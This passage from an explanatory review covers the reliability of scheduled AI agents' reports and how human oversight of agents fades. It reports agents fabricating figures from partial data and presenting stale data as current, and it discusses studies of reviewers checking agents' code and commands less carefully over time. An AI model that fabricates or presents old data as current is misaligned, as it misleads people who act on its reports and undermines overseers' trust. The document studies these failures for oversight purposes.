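| $4,000 | Yes | No | Stale |
| $4,500 | No | No | Reasoning error |

The method may miss some stale answers. If the agent combines yesterday's number of licences with last week's price, the result may not match the correct answer for any one time. The method then counts it as a reasoning error, although old data caused it.

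In the 28-day test, correct answers fell from 117 to 66 out of 180 when the researchers turned off scheduled refreshes. Stale answers rose from 4 to 45, which accounts for most of that fall. The model, questions and instructions stayed the same, so the change came from the data. Twenty-five of the 45 stale answers were about staff or licence assignments, which the system normally refreshed every day.

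With refreshes on, only 4 of the 63 wrong answers were stale. Most of the rest came from questions about quantities that the researchers had not set up in the system's catalogue, so the model had to write its own database query. An operator who knew only that about a third of the answers were wrong might put a lot of effort into keeping the data fresh and fix very few of the errors.

### Whether agents notice that time has passed

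Agents that keep earlier conversations or notes have to decide whether a value they already have is still good enough. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with conversations in 76 settings, from patent records, which hardly change, to stock prices. In each conversation, an agent had looked something up, and the user asked a follow-up question a few seconds to several months later.

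At least five people judged whether the agent should look the information up again or answer from what it had. The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 cases in which these people clearly agreed. Each model's score is the average of two rates: how often it looked things up when people thought it should, and how often it answered from what it had when people thought it didn't need to look. A model that always looks things up gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, which is no better than guessing.

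The best of 18 models scored just over 55% when nothing in the conversation showed how long the gap had been. Even when the researchers put the date and time on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models then looked things up more often, whether or not people thought it necessary.

The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in less than 4% of cases. Models looked things up more often in longer conversations, so they may use the number of messages to roughly estimate how much time has passed. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect.

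People's opinions are an imperfect standard, since a stock price might happen not to change in three hours. Still, a score of 65% or less on cases where people agreed is poor.

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do once they know the date. In one conversation, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the agent's notes contain advice on how to prepare. On 5 June, the user asks the agent, which can check a clock, how to plan the evening.

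Four of the five models nearly always checked it, but 42 of 92 answers from agents that had checked still treated the appointment as upcoming. The researchers also examined 346 answers from several versions of the test where they could see the model's reasoning. In 116 of them, the model noted that the date had passed but still told the user to prepare for the appointment.

Longer gaps didn't make the agents more careful. After four months, they made the mistake at least as often as after one.

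In one version of the test, the researchers added a note that gave the current date and the appointment's date, and stated whether the appointment had passed. None of the 189 answers they could classify then treated it as upcoming. Cheng and colleagues found that telling models how much time had passed hardly helped. The results may differ because a model told that "three hours have passed" must still judge whether that is too long for this kind of data, while the note about the appointment included the conclusion.

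Agents can also miss an old date in the data itself. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, asked agents for the current population of India and gave them the 2011 census figure, about 1.21 billion, with its year. Three of five agents presented it as current, although two of those three ran on the same model. The other two noticed the old date and gave the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. The agents passed an average of 5.0 out of ten such tests with old data, compared with 8.6 for timeouts and 9.4 for other error messages from the tool.

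Agents with a long memory can also hold an old and a new version of the same fact. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that how much keeping both versions hurts depends partly on the order the model sees them in and whether the year is shown.

### Which models the researchers tested

| Experiment | Models |
|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Sethi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with some tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b |
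| ChurnBench | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Cheng and colleagues | 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and several small open models |
| Su and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5, hy3, qwen3-vl-plus |
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Qwen3 |

The strongest models of late 2026 are missing from this list. One experiment used Claude Opus 5.5, but only to grade the answers. Many companies run scheduled jobs on small, cheap models, so the results are still relevant, but they can't show how the best models would do.

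Newer models may do much better on some of these tests. When the agent had checked the clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash treated the past appointment as upcoming in 20 of 24 answers, and its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in none of 21. But the agent in that test had all the information it needed. When half of a revenue table is missing, nothing in the remaining half shows it, so a more capable model does better only if it checks whether the table is complete. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least overall in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, but still did so in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

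### From planted faults to daily reports

These rates come from runs in which the researchers planted a fault. A real data source may work properly for months, so the rates don't measure the share of real reports that are wrong. If partial data arrived on one morning in 100, and an agent turned it into a false report 38.3% of the time, about 0.4% of reports would be wrong for this reason.

That calculation assumes each fault lasts one morning, but many last longer. For those, the result depends on whether the agent gets a new chance to notice the fault each day. If it did, with a 38.3% chance of missing the fault each time, it would miss the same fault five mornings in a row less than 1% of the time.

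But agents tend to respond the same way when given the same case again. When Su and colleagues ran 48 of their test cases several times, the agent was consistent in 35 of them, treating the appointment as upcoming either every time or never. If agents are equally consistent with missing rows, one that overlooks them on Monday will probably overlook them for the rest of the week.

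## Experiments on people who monitor reliable automation

When an agent overlooks the same missing rows every morning, the last person who can catch the mistake is usually the report's reader, who has seen weeks of good reports. Psychologists studied how people check reliable machines long before language models existed, mostly with simulated cockpits and control rooms.

### The job that automation leaves to people

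*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator monitors it. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the remaining tasks to the operator, who has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring automation. Laboratory studies had found that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring effectively once the automation has worked acceptably for a long time. A classic way to hold their attention was to make them copy readings into a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

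An operator also needs to know what the readings should be. Many operators in 1983 had once controlled their plants by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later operators would have the same knowledge. For example, a manager who used to phone five warehouses every morning would know that one had been shipping all week, and would doubt an unchanged stock figure. Her successor, who has only read the automated report, wouldn't know about the shipments and would have no reason to doubt the figure.

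The half-hour limit applies to continuous watching, so we can infer little from it about a report that takes two minutes to read. The effect of a long record of reliability is more relevant.

Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare faults, with "alarms on alarms" if necessary, but pointed out that somebody must then notice when an alarm stops working. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a control system can hide a fault by compensating for it until nobody can control the fault. Her paper argues from earlier studies and contains no new experiment.

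### Steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether reliable automation makes people miss its failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored the instruments for malfunctions.

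An earlier report from the same laboratory, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the task in detail and gives results from 24 people. Four meters showed temperatures and pressures, and their pointers normally moved around the centre of the scale. In a malfunction, a pointer moved around a different point. If the software detected this, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. If the software missed the malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

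Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. For half of the people, the software caught the same number in every block, 14 for some and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

The researchers told all participants that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. From the second block onwards, the group whose software changed in reliability caught significantly more of the missed malfunctions, and after the fourth block it caught more than 80%. Detection stayed low in the group whose software had constant reliability.

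For the last 20 minutes, the software detected no malfunctions. People in the constant group then improved, but they still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group. The two groups had done equally well when they did the whole task by hand. The constant group was also no better at steering or managing fuel, so they had not shifted their effort to those tasks.

In the 1993 experiments, the difference between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes, but only when people had other tasks besides watching the meters. When watching the meters was their only task, people caught the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. A manager who reads a report while answering messages is closer to the situation with several tasks.

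The instructions may have made detection worse overall, since the researchers told people to focus on steering and fuel. But both groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between the groups. A more serious limit is that the software, which missed one malfunction in eight, was far less reliable than a report that is wrong once in 200 runs. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could still matter at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but did not test any that high.

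The effect does not appear in every task. In a simulated air traffic control task, a computer aid did not measurably reduce people's ability to detect the problems it missed.

### What people miss when they have an aid

The flight simulation compared two kinds of automation, so it couldn't show how people would have done with none. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that tested this. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft, responded when its symbol passed marked points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone.

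Half of the participants had an aid that displayed a message when they needed to respond. The experimenter told them that the aid could miss events or give false instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid gave no message for six and a false instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no message, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18. An omission error is a failure to respond because the automation raised no alarm. A commission error is following the automation when it is wrong. Students with the aid made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six, and nearly a quarter of them followed every false instruction.

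An automated report can lead to both kinds of error. An owner makes an omission error by doing nothing about a problem because a periodic check sent no message, while a manager who doesn't reorder stock because the report wrongly lists 2,000 units makes a commission error.

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it gave correct notice of about 81% of events, when the actual figure was 94%. Overconfidence in the aid therefore doesn't fully explain these results. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

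The aid still improved the overall score, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. Students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. The aid is worth having if every event matters equally, but the students would have been better off without it if an error matters at least twice as much when the aid fails as on an ordinary event.

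### A second reader

An obvious remedy is to have two people read each report. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 96 working in pairs and 48 alone. One member of each pair steered and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events and also did written multiplication problems, to represent a co-pilot's other duties.

On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six events without a message, or about 31%, and pairs did no better than people working alone. If the two people in a pair missed events independently, both should miss the same one only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. A benefit that large should have been easy to detect with this many students.

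Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise conclude in their published account of the experiment that teams were as likely as individuals to miss events and to follow false instructions. This may be because people put in less effort when they share responsibility. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

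This experiment gave both people the same display and the same aid, much as two managers might receive the same report. It did not test a second person with a different source of information, such as a warehouse worker who can look at the shelves. The multiplication problems also left the second person less time to watch.

Skitka tried other remedies at the same time. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

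| Training | Commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify instructions | 3.84 |
| You must verify instructions | 3.31 |
| Explanation of both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the explanation reliably reduced commission errors. The word "Verify" made no difference, which suggests that the standard line at the bottom of many automated reports asking readers to check important figures may not help either. None of the measures reduced omission errors, possibly because a missing message, unlike a false instruction, gives people nothing to check.

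### Meeting failures in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment that let trainees experience failures, because a warning is easy to forget. Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom the researchers later excluded, learned to supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. A diagnostic aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, named the cause and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by opening displays of tank levels, gas flows and recent trends.

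The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail. During training it worked perfectly for half the students, but for the others it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the researchers gave them feedback to make sure they knew about both. The main test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

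| | Only heard that the aid could fail | Experienced missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fault 10, the first without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Missed fault 13, the second without an alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms also checked more when nothing seemed wrong, opening displays about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the other students. The groups were nearly equal by the second missed alarm, probably because the other students had learned the same lesson from the first.

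The lesson did not carry over to the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all students carried out the wrong repair for the last fault. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which students saw false diagnoses. Those students later checked diagnoses more carefully but did not check more while the aid was silent.

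This suggests that people learn to distrust the particular thing that failed. A manager who once received a report with a warehouse missing may count the warehouses every day afterwards and still never check the date on each figure. The groups were small, though. The students were also tested right after the training, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been as careful six months later. Planting errors in live reports to keep readers alert would repeat the lesson.

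### Rare faults

People miss rare things even when no machine is helping them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It happens partly because people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner.

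Anyone who looks long enough in a luggage search can see the tool, but a stale stock figure has no visible mark. It may also appear in fewer than one report in 100.

Faults are also rare when automation is good, so people may miss some of them because they are rare rather than because they trust the machine. Rarity can't fully explain the results of the flight simulation. Software that caught 9 of 16 malfunctions left seven for a person to catch, and software that caught 14 left two. If rarity were the main cause, people with the worse software should have caught a larger share of what was left, but the two constant subgroups did not differ significantly. However, only 24 people took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

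### Complacency as a matter of attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains complacency mainly through attention, rather than the laziness or self-satisfaction that the word usually implies. People have limited attention, and when other tasks compete for it, they give less to the automated task because it seems to be going well.

This account fits the flight simulation, where people neglected the meters only when they had other tasks. It also applies to people who look at the right information without taking it in. Of the students who carried out the wrong repair in the spacecraft experiment, 20% had opened every display they needed to see that the diagnosis was false, so a record of the displays they opened would have shown a complete check.

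A log can show that a manager opened a report, scrolled to the end or clicked an approval button, but it can't show that she thought about the figures.

According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't overcome it. The review also concludes that training and instructions can't prevent people from wrongly following automation. The experiments above are a little more encouraging, because training substantially reduced some errors, though it didn't eliminate them.

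### When checking less makes sense

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to the idea of complacency. Checking takes time, and somebody with a reliable system should check it less than somebody with an unreliable one. A missed fault therefore doesn't prove that a person was complacent. To prove complacency, a researcher has to establish how much checking was right and show that the person did less.

Bahner and colleagues partly answered this by listing the displays needed to verify each diagnosis, then scoring the share of them that each student opened. But their list defines a complete check, which may not be worth making every time. Too much checking can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators did worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

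A simple standard is to check whenever the expected loss from not checking is greater than the cost of the check. If *p* is the probability that today's report is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong report, and *c* the cost of a check, a reader should check when:

***p* × *L* > *c***

Suppose a manager takes 6 minutes to check a report, and acting on a wrong one gives her 300 minutes of extra work. The extra work takes 50 times as long as the check, so she should check whenever *p*, the probability that the report is wrong, is above 1/50, or 2%.

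She doesn't know *p*, but she can estimate it from experience. A traditional method is Laplace's rule of succession. It starts from the assumption that every error rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. After *n* checks that found no error, it gives this estimate of the chance that the next report is wrong:

***p* = 1/(*n* + 2)**

After 8 clean checks the estimate is 10%, so the expected loss is 30 minutes and a 6-minute check is well worth doing. After 48 clean checks the estimate is 2% and the expected loss is 6 minutes, the same time the check takes. One more clean check would bring the expected loss below that. A manager who reads a report every working day would reach this point in just under ten weeks.

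On this reasoning, a manager who stops checking in the third month is making good use of her time. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) reports a related result for whole economies. In its model, people who can process only limited information are unprepared for unlikely events, especially if the right response has little to do with what they normally do.

The experiments only partly support the rational account. It explains why people check more after they have seen a failure, as the students in the spacecraft experiment did. It explains the flight simulation results less well. People whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block caught about the same share of those misses as people whose software missed two, or a smaller one.

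By the same standard, some of the students probably did check too little. Each student in the spacecraft experiment had seen about 20 correct diagnoses before the false one, which gives an estimated chance of between 4% and 5% that the next would be wrong. They should still have been verifying every diagnosis in full if missing a false one was 50 times as bad as doing a check, but could reasonably have stopped if it was only ten times as bad. The experiment did not assign a value to either, so we can't say for certain which students were complacent.

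### Why a clean record proves little about silent errors

Under Laplace's rule, a check counts as clean only if it would have revealed an error. Many readers apply a much weaker test and count a report as another good one if it arrives with its usual headings and believable numbers.

Let *s* be the share of wrong reports that such a glance would reveal. If *s* is small, a wrong report passes almost as often as a right one, so passing is weak evidence. After many clean glances, the estimated chance of an error is roughly 1/(*s*(*n* + 2)), not 1/(*n* + 2). With the same starting assumption as before, the results are:

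| Share of wrong reports that a check reveals | Estimated error rate after 48 clean checks | Clean checks needed to reach 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 48 |
| 50% | 4% | 98 |
| 5% | 31% | 998 |
| 0% | 50% | Never |

The 50% in the last row is the estimate Laplace's rule gives before any evidence. Most people would start lower, since they know that few reporting programs are wrong half of the time. But a reader whose glances cannot catch errors should keep whatever estimate she started with. If her glances catch one in 20 of the wrong reports, she needs 998 clean glances, or about four years of working days, to reach the estimate she would have reached after 48 clean full checks.

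The manager with the frozen warehouse feed is near the bottom of the table. A reported total of 10,000 units looks the same to her whether the shelves hold 10,000 or 9,400, and each morning's report makes her more confident without giving her a reason to be.

Even full checks are good evidence only for a limited time. Laplace's rule works only if the error rate stays the same, but a supplier can rename a field or a company can install new software at any time. After such a change, the manager can infer very little about new reports from forty-eight clean checks made before it. If she has stopped checking by then, she won't find out that her estimate is out of date.

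In the flight simulation, people whose software varied in reliability kept catching its failures, which is some evidence that people respond to this kind of change when they can see it. Readers of automated reports usually don't see such variation, because the software works for months and then one source fails and stays broken.

Checking is also more worthwhile when faults persist. Suppose a fault starts on average once in 200 reports. The chance that one starts today is 0.5%, well below the manager's threshold of 2%, so she would be right never to check if each fault affected only one report. But a fault that started in an earlier report and was never caught still affects today's. The chance that today's report is wrong therefore rises by about half a percentage point with each unchecked report, and reaches 2% after four.

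She can do slightly better by checking a little sooner, because finding a fault also prevents the wrong reports that would have followed. If she checks every *k*th report fully and repairs any fault at once, the average cost per report is approximately:

**cost = *c*/*k* + (*L*/200) × (*k* − 1)/2**

The first term is the cost of checking, spread over *k* reports. The second is the loss from wrong reports, since a fault affects an average of (*k* − 1)/2 reports before the next check finds it. With *c* at 6 minutes and *L* at 300, the costs are:

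| How often the manager checks | Average cost per report |
|---|---|
| Every report | 6.0 minutes |
| Every 3rd report | 3.5 minutes |
| Every 10th report | 7.4 minutes |
| Every 30th report | 22 minutes |
| Never, with faults coming to light after 14 wrong reports | 20 minutes |

Checking every third report is the cheapest policy here. A manager who checks only every thirtieth does slightly worse than one who never checks, because the last row assumes that somebody else notices each fault after 14 wrong reports. The best interval depends on the square root of the costs and the fault rate, so it changes proportionally less than they do. If faults were a hundred times rarer, at one in 20,000 reports, the best interval would be about 28 reports, still more often than once every six weeks for a daily report.

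These figures apply only to checks that would reveal the fault. To catch the frozen feed, the manager would have to compare the stock figure with something other than the report, such as a count of the shelves, which may take more than six minutes. If a check took an hour, the best interval would be about nine reports, and most faults would produce several wrong reports before she found them.

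## What records of real review work show about human checking

A company can't easily record how carefully its managers read a morning report, but software teams keep detailed records of how they check code. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a pull request, which other people can inspect before someone merges it. AI agents now submit pull requests too. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records who reviewed each request, when, what they wrote and whether they approved it. These records cover months of ordinary work, whereas the experiments on automation lasted a few hours at most.

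### Rising approval and fewer comments

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether people check AI agents' code less carefully as they get used to it. They used review records from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that agents submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects. It contains 16,895 reviews by 2,494 people over about seven months of 2025. The researchers studied the 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. Four agents, GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, wrote nearly all the code.

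The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

They also put the reviews in order of each reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths. The change was gradual, so the difference is larger between the two ends:

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
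|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The researchers report that the number of inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, and the number of words in them fell by about 28%.

Reviewers whose approval rate rose the most tended to have the largest drop in comments. The correlation was −0.556, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review than before, while those with a stable approval rate wrote about as many.

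### Trust, workload or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code is usually good, so their trust is justified. They may have too many requests to review, so they let more through. Or they may have got into the habit of approving after many approvals that caused no trouble. The researchers favour the third explanation and think a growing workload makes the habit worse.

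Their main evidence is the fall in comments. They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more requests but still inspect each one as closely as before. But the number of comments reflects both how many problems a reviewer found and how closely they looked. If the code had fewer problems, someone who still read every line would approve more and comment less.

The size of the fall in comments is consistent with this. Reviews without an approval made up 72.1% of the earliest tenth and 57.6% of the latest. If only those reviews contain inline comments, there were 1.40 comments per unapproved review at the start and 1.37 at the end, and the fall is almost entirely a side effect of the rise in approvals. The comments did get a little shorter, since the same calculation gives 9% fewer words per unapproved review. Real approvals sometimes come with comments, so habit may still have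 contributed. But the correlation of −0.556 can't show that it did, because approving and commenting are partly alternatives.

The researchers made several other comparisons:

- **Code by people.** In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' requests and 37.8% of people's requests in the same projects. By June they approved agents' requests about 10 percentage points more often than people's. So they did not become more lenient with everyone, as reviewers who were simply overworked might have done. Justified trust and habit could both apply to agents alone.
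- **Size of the changes.** The agents' requests did not get shorter, but code can improve without getting shorter.
- **Experience and date.** The number of requests a person had already reviewed predicted approval better than the date did. This counts against the idea that the agents simply improved with each update. It doesn't count against justified trust, because people also learn what an agent does well by reviewing its work. The two factors are hard to separate in any case, since each person's later reviews also have later dates, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews.
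- **Waiting time.** The typical time between a request's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This suggests a growing backlog, but the researchers found no clear link between a longer wait and approval.
- **Different agents.** The rise was clear only for Copilot, at 9.1 percentage points. It was 3.8 points for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, small enough to be chance, and approval of Cursor's requests fell slightly. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, the rise was about 9 points for Copilot, Devin and Codex alike, as a general habit would predict, but that group was small.

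Nobody measured whether the agents' code improved during those seven months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if it did. The data is therefore good evidence that reviewers came to treat agents' code more favourably, but only weak evidence that habit was the cause.

### Whether anyone reviews the code at all

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the merged pull requests from AI agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests from people.

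They present this as contrary to the finding of fading scrutiny, but both could be true. Yu and colleagues counted only reviews that took place, so their data leaves out requests that nobody reviewed. A team could therefore start reviewing every request while its reviewers became less careful. The periods also differ, since the first study's data ends around when the share of unreviewed requests began to fall.

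It is uncertain what "reviewed" means. For 40.1% of agents' requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for requests by people. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that data like this can show what is changing but not why.

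Other studies also have conflicting results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one in which people often steered the agent instead of independently reviewing its code, and another in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code needed more corrections.

### Watching instead of approving

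In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the user for approval before each action by default, but users could let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. People with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they were not simply checking less. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. New users interrupted about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, in which new users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

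Interruptions by experienced users are reasonable evidence that they are still paying some attention, since someone who has stopped watching can't interrupt at a useful moment. They are weaker evidence that these users catch as many mistakes, because not every interruption corrects one. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied a correction or missing technical information, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more intervention.

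The two groups may have differed from the start. The data on experience covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, so these were unusually heavy users.

A scheduled agent works with nobody watching, so its owner can check only after the report has arrived.

### What review time, overrides and comments can show

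All of these studies infer scrutiny from how long a review took, how often the reviewer rejected or changed the agent's work, and how much the reviewer wrote. A sudden drop in any of these is a good reason to investigate. A very short review can prove poor checking, because nobody can read 400 lines of code in ten seconds. But a long review doesn't prove careful checking, since the reviewer may have left the page open while doing something else.

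The override rate is harder to interpret than it seems. Let *f* be the share of the agent's work that is faulty and *d* the share of those faults that the reviewer catches. If reviewers object only to faulty work, then:

**override rate = *f* × *d***

The reviewer's records contain the override rate but neither *f* nor *d*. The rate of requested changes in the GitHub data halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. With invented values for *f* and *d*, that fall could have come about in two very different ways:

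| | Faulty requests (*f*) | Faults caught (*d*) | Changes requested | Faulty requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reviews | 14% | 80% | 11.2% | 2.8% |
| Later, if the code improved | 7% | 80% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Later, if checking weakened | 14% | 40% | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The number of missed faults halves in one case and triples in the other, although the override rate is the same. Comment counts have the same problem, because they also depend on how many faults there are to find. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to know which pieces of work were faulty.

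Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take another action. This rate could reflect careful checking if 97% of the requests are safe. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

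Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is better evidence of habit than the GitHub data. The planted command was dangerous whenever it appeared, so better work by the agent can't explain the fall. But people who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the beginning. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check.

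The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is longer than a request to run a command and appears less often, so people may read it more carefully. They may also reject plans that contain no error because they want something else.

### People who checked and still missed the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) records in much more detail what people do when an agent's work has a hidden fault. Its laboratory experiment can't show how people behave over months, but the researchers knew where every fault was.

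Thirty-six people used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, failed an automatic check in another, and passed the check despite a fault in the third. The researchers told the participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

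They found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 79% of the attempts where they missed it, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, the reviewers did something beyond the required automatic check. In 23 attempts, though, they did only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its own code. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example might not reveal this error. Testing a charge of 50 with a refund of 50 would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the code would return 50.

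In 35 attempts, people produced evidence that showed the fault, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

Some measures did differ between success and failure. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, partly because repairing a fault takes time. When they dealt with the fault, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing were not reliable signs of good checking.

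People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign of whether they had caught a fault than their confidence was, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. Sixteen people caught one hidden fault and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the task where they caught the fault.

After the first round, the researchers showed people how their code had actually performed. In the second round, people fixed 51% of the hidden faults, up from 28%. They did not check more often, but they aimed their checks better and understood the results better. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement.

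An obvious failure had a much shorter effect. People fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 attempts when it came directly after a task with a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That second group had only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the result is worrying for daily reporting, where 200 correct reports may follow a failure.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to AI agents. It argues that the more people rely on an agent, the more they lose the skills they need to supervise it. The experiment supports one step of this argument, that supervision takes skill. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. The experiment did not test whether skill declines, and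 people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at finding the faults.

### Readers of recurring reports

None of these studies observed people reading recurring reports or dashboards. Most of their evidence is about code or about people working with an agent in a session, and both differ from a morning report in ways that affect checking.

Pull requests and requests to run a command usually need someone's approval, but reports don't. Reports have no override rate, and a manager who checks every figure and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who deletes the message unread. For these reasons, readers of reports may well check less than code reviewers do.

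Someone reading the stock report also has less to check with than a code reviewer, because they see only a total, while the reviewer can see which lines of code changed and run the program. But a manager who orders stock from the report has a stronger reason to care about it than a paid tester has to care about a practice project.

The closest thing to a recurring report in Anthropic's study is a group of automated status checks, which agents carried out during heartbeats. Claude scored groups of agent actions from 1 to 10, and these checks scored 8.0 for autonomy, among the highest of any group, and 1.1 for risk. The autonomy score suggests that such checks run with very little human direction, but it doesn't show whether anyone reads the results. The low risk score offers limited reassurance because it applies only to checking a system. If the check wrongly finds that all is well, the harm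 depends on what the owner then fails to do.

The most important difference may be how soon people get feedback. People in the programming experiment learned within the hour that code they had trusted was wrong, and many then checked better. The manager with the frozen warehouse feed may not learn that the report was wrong until day 34, when the shelves are empty.

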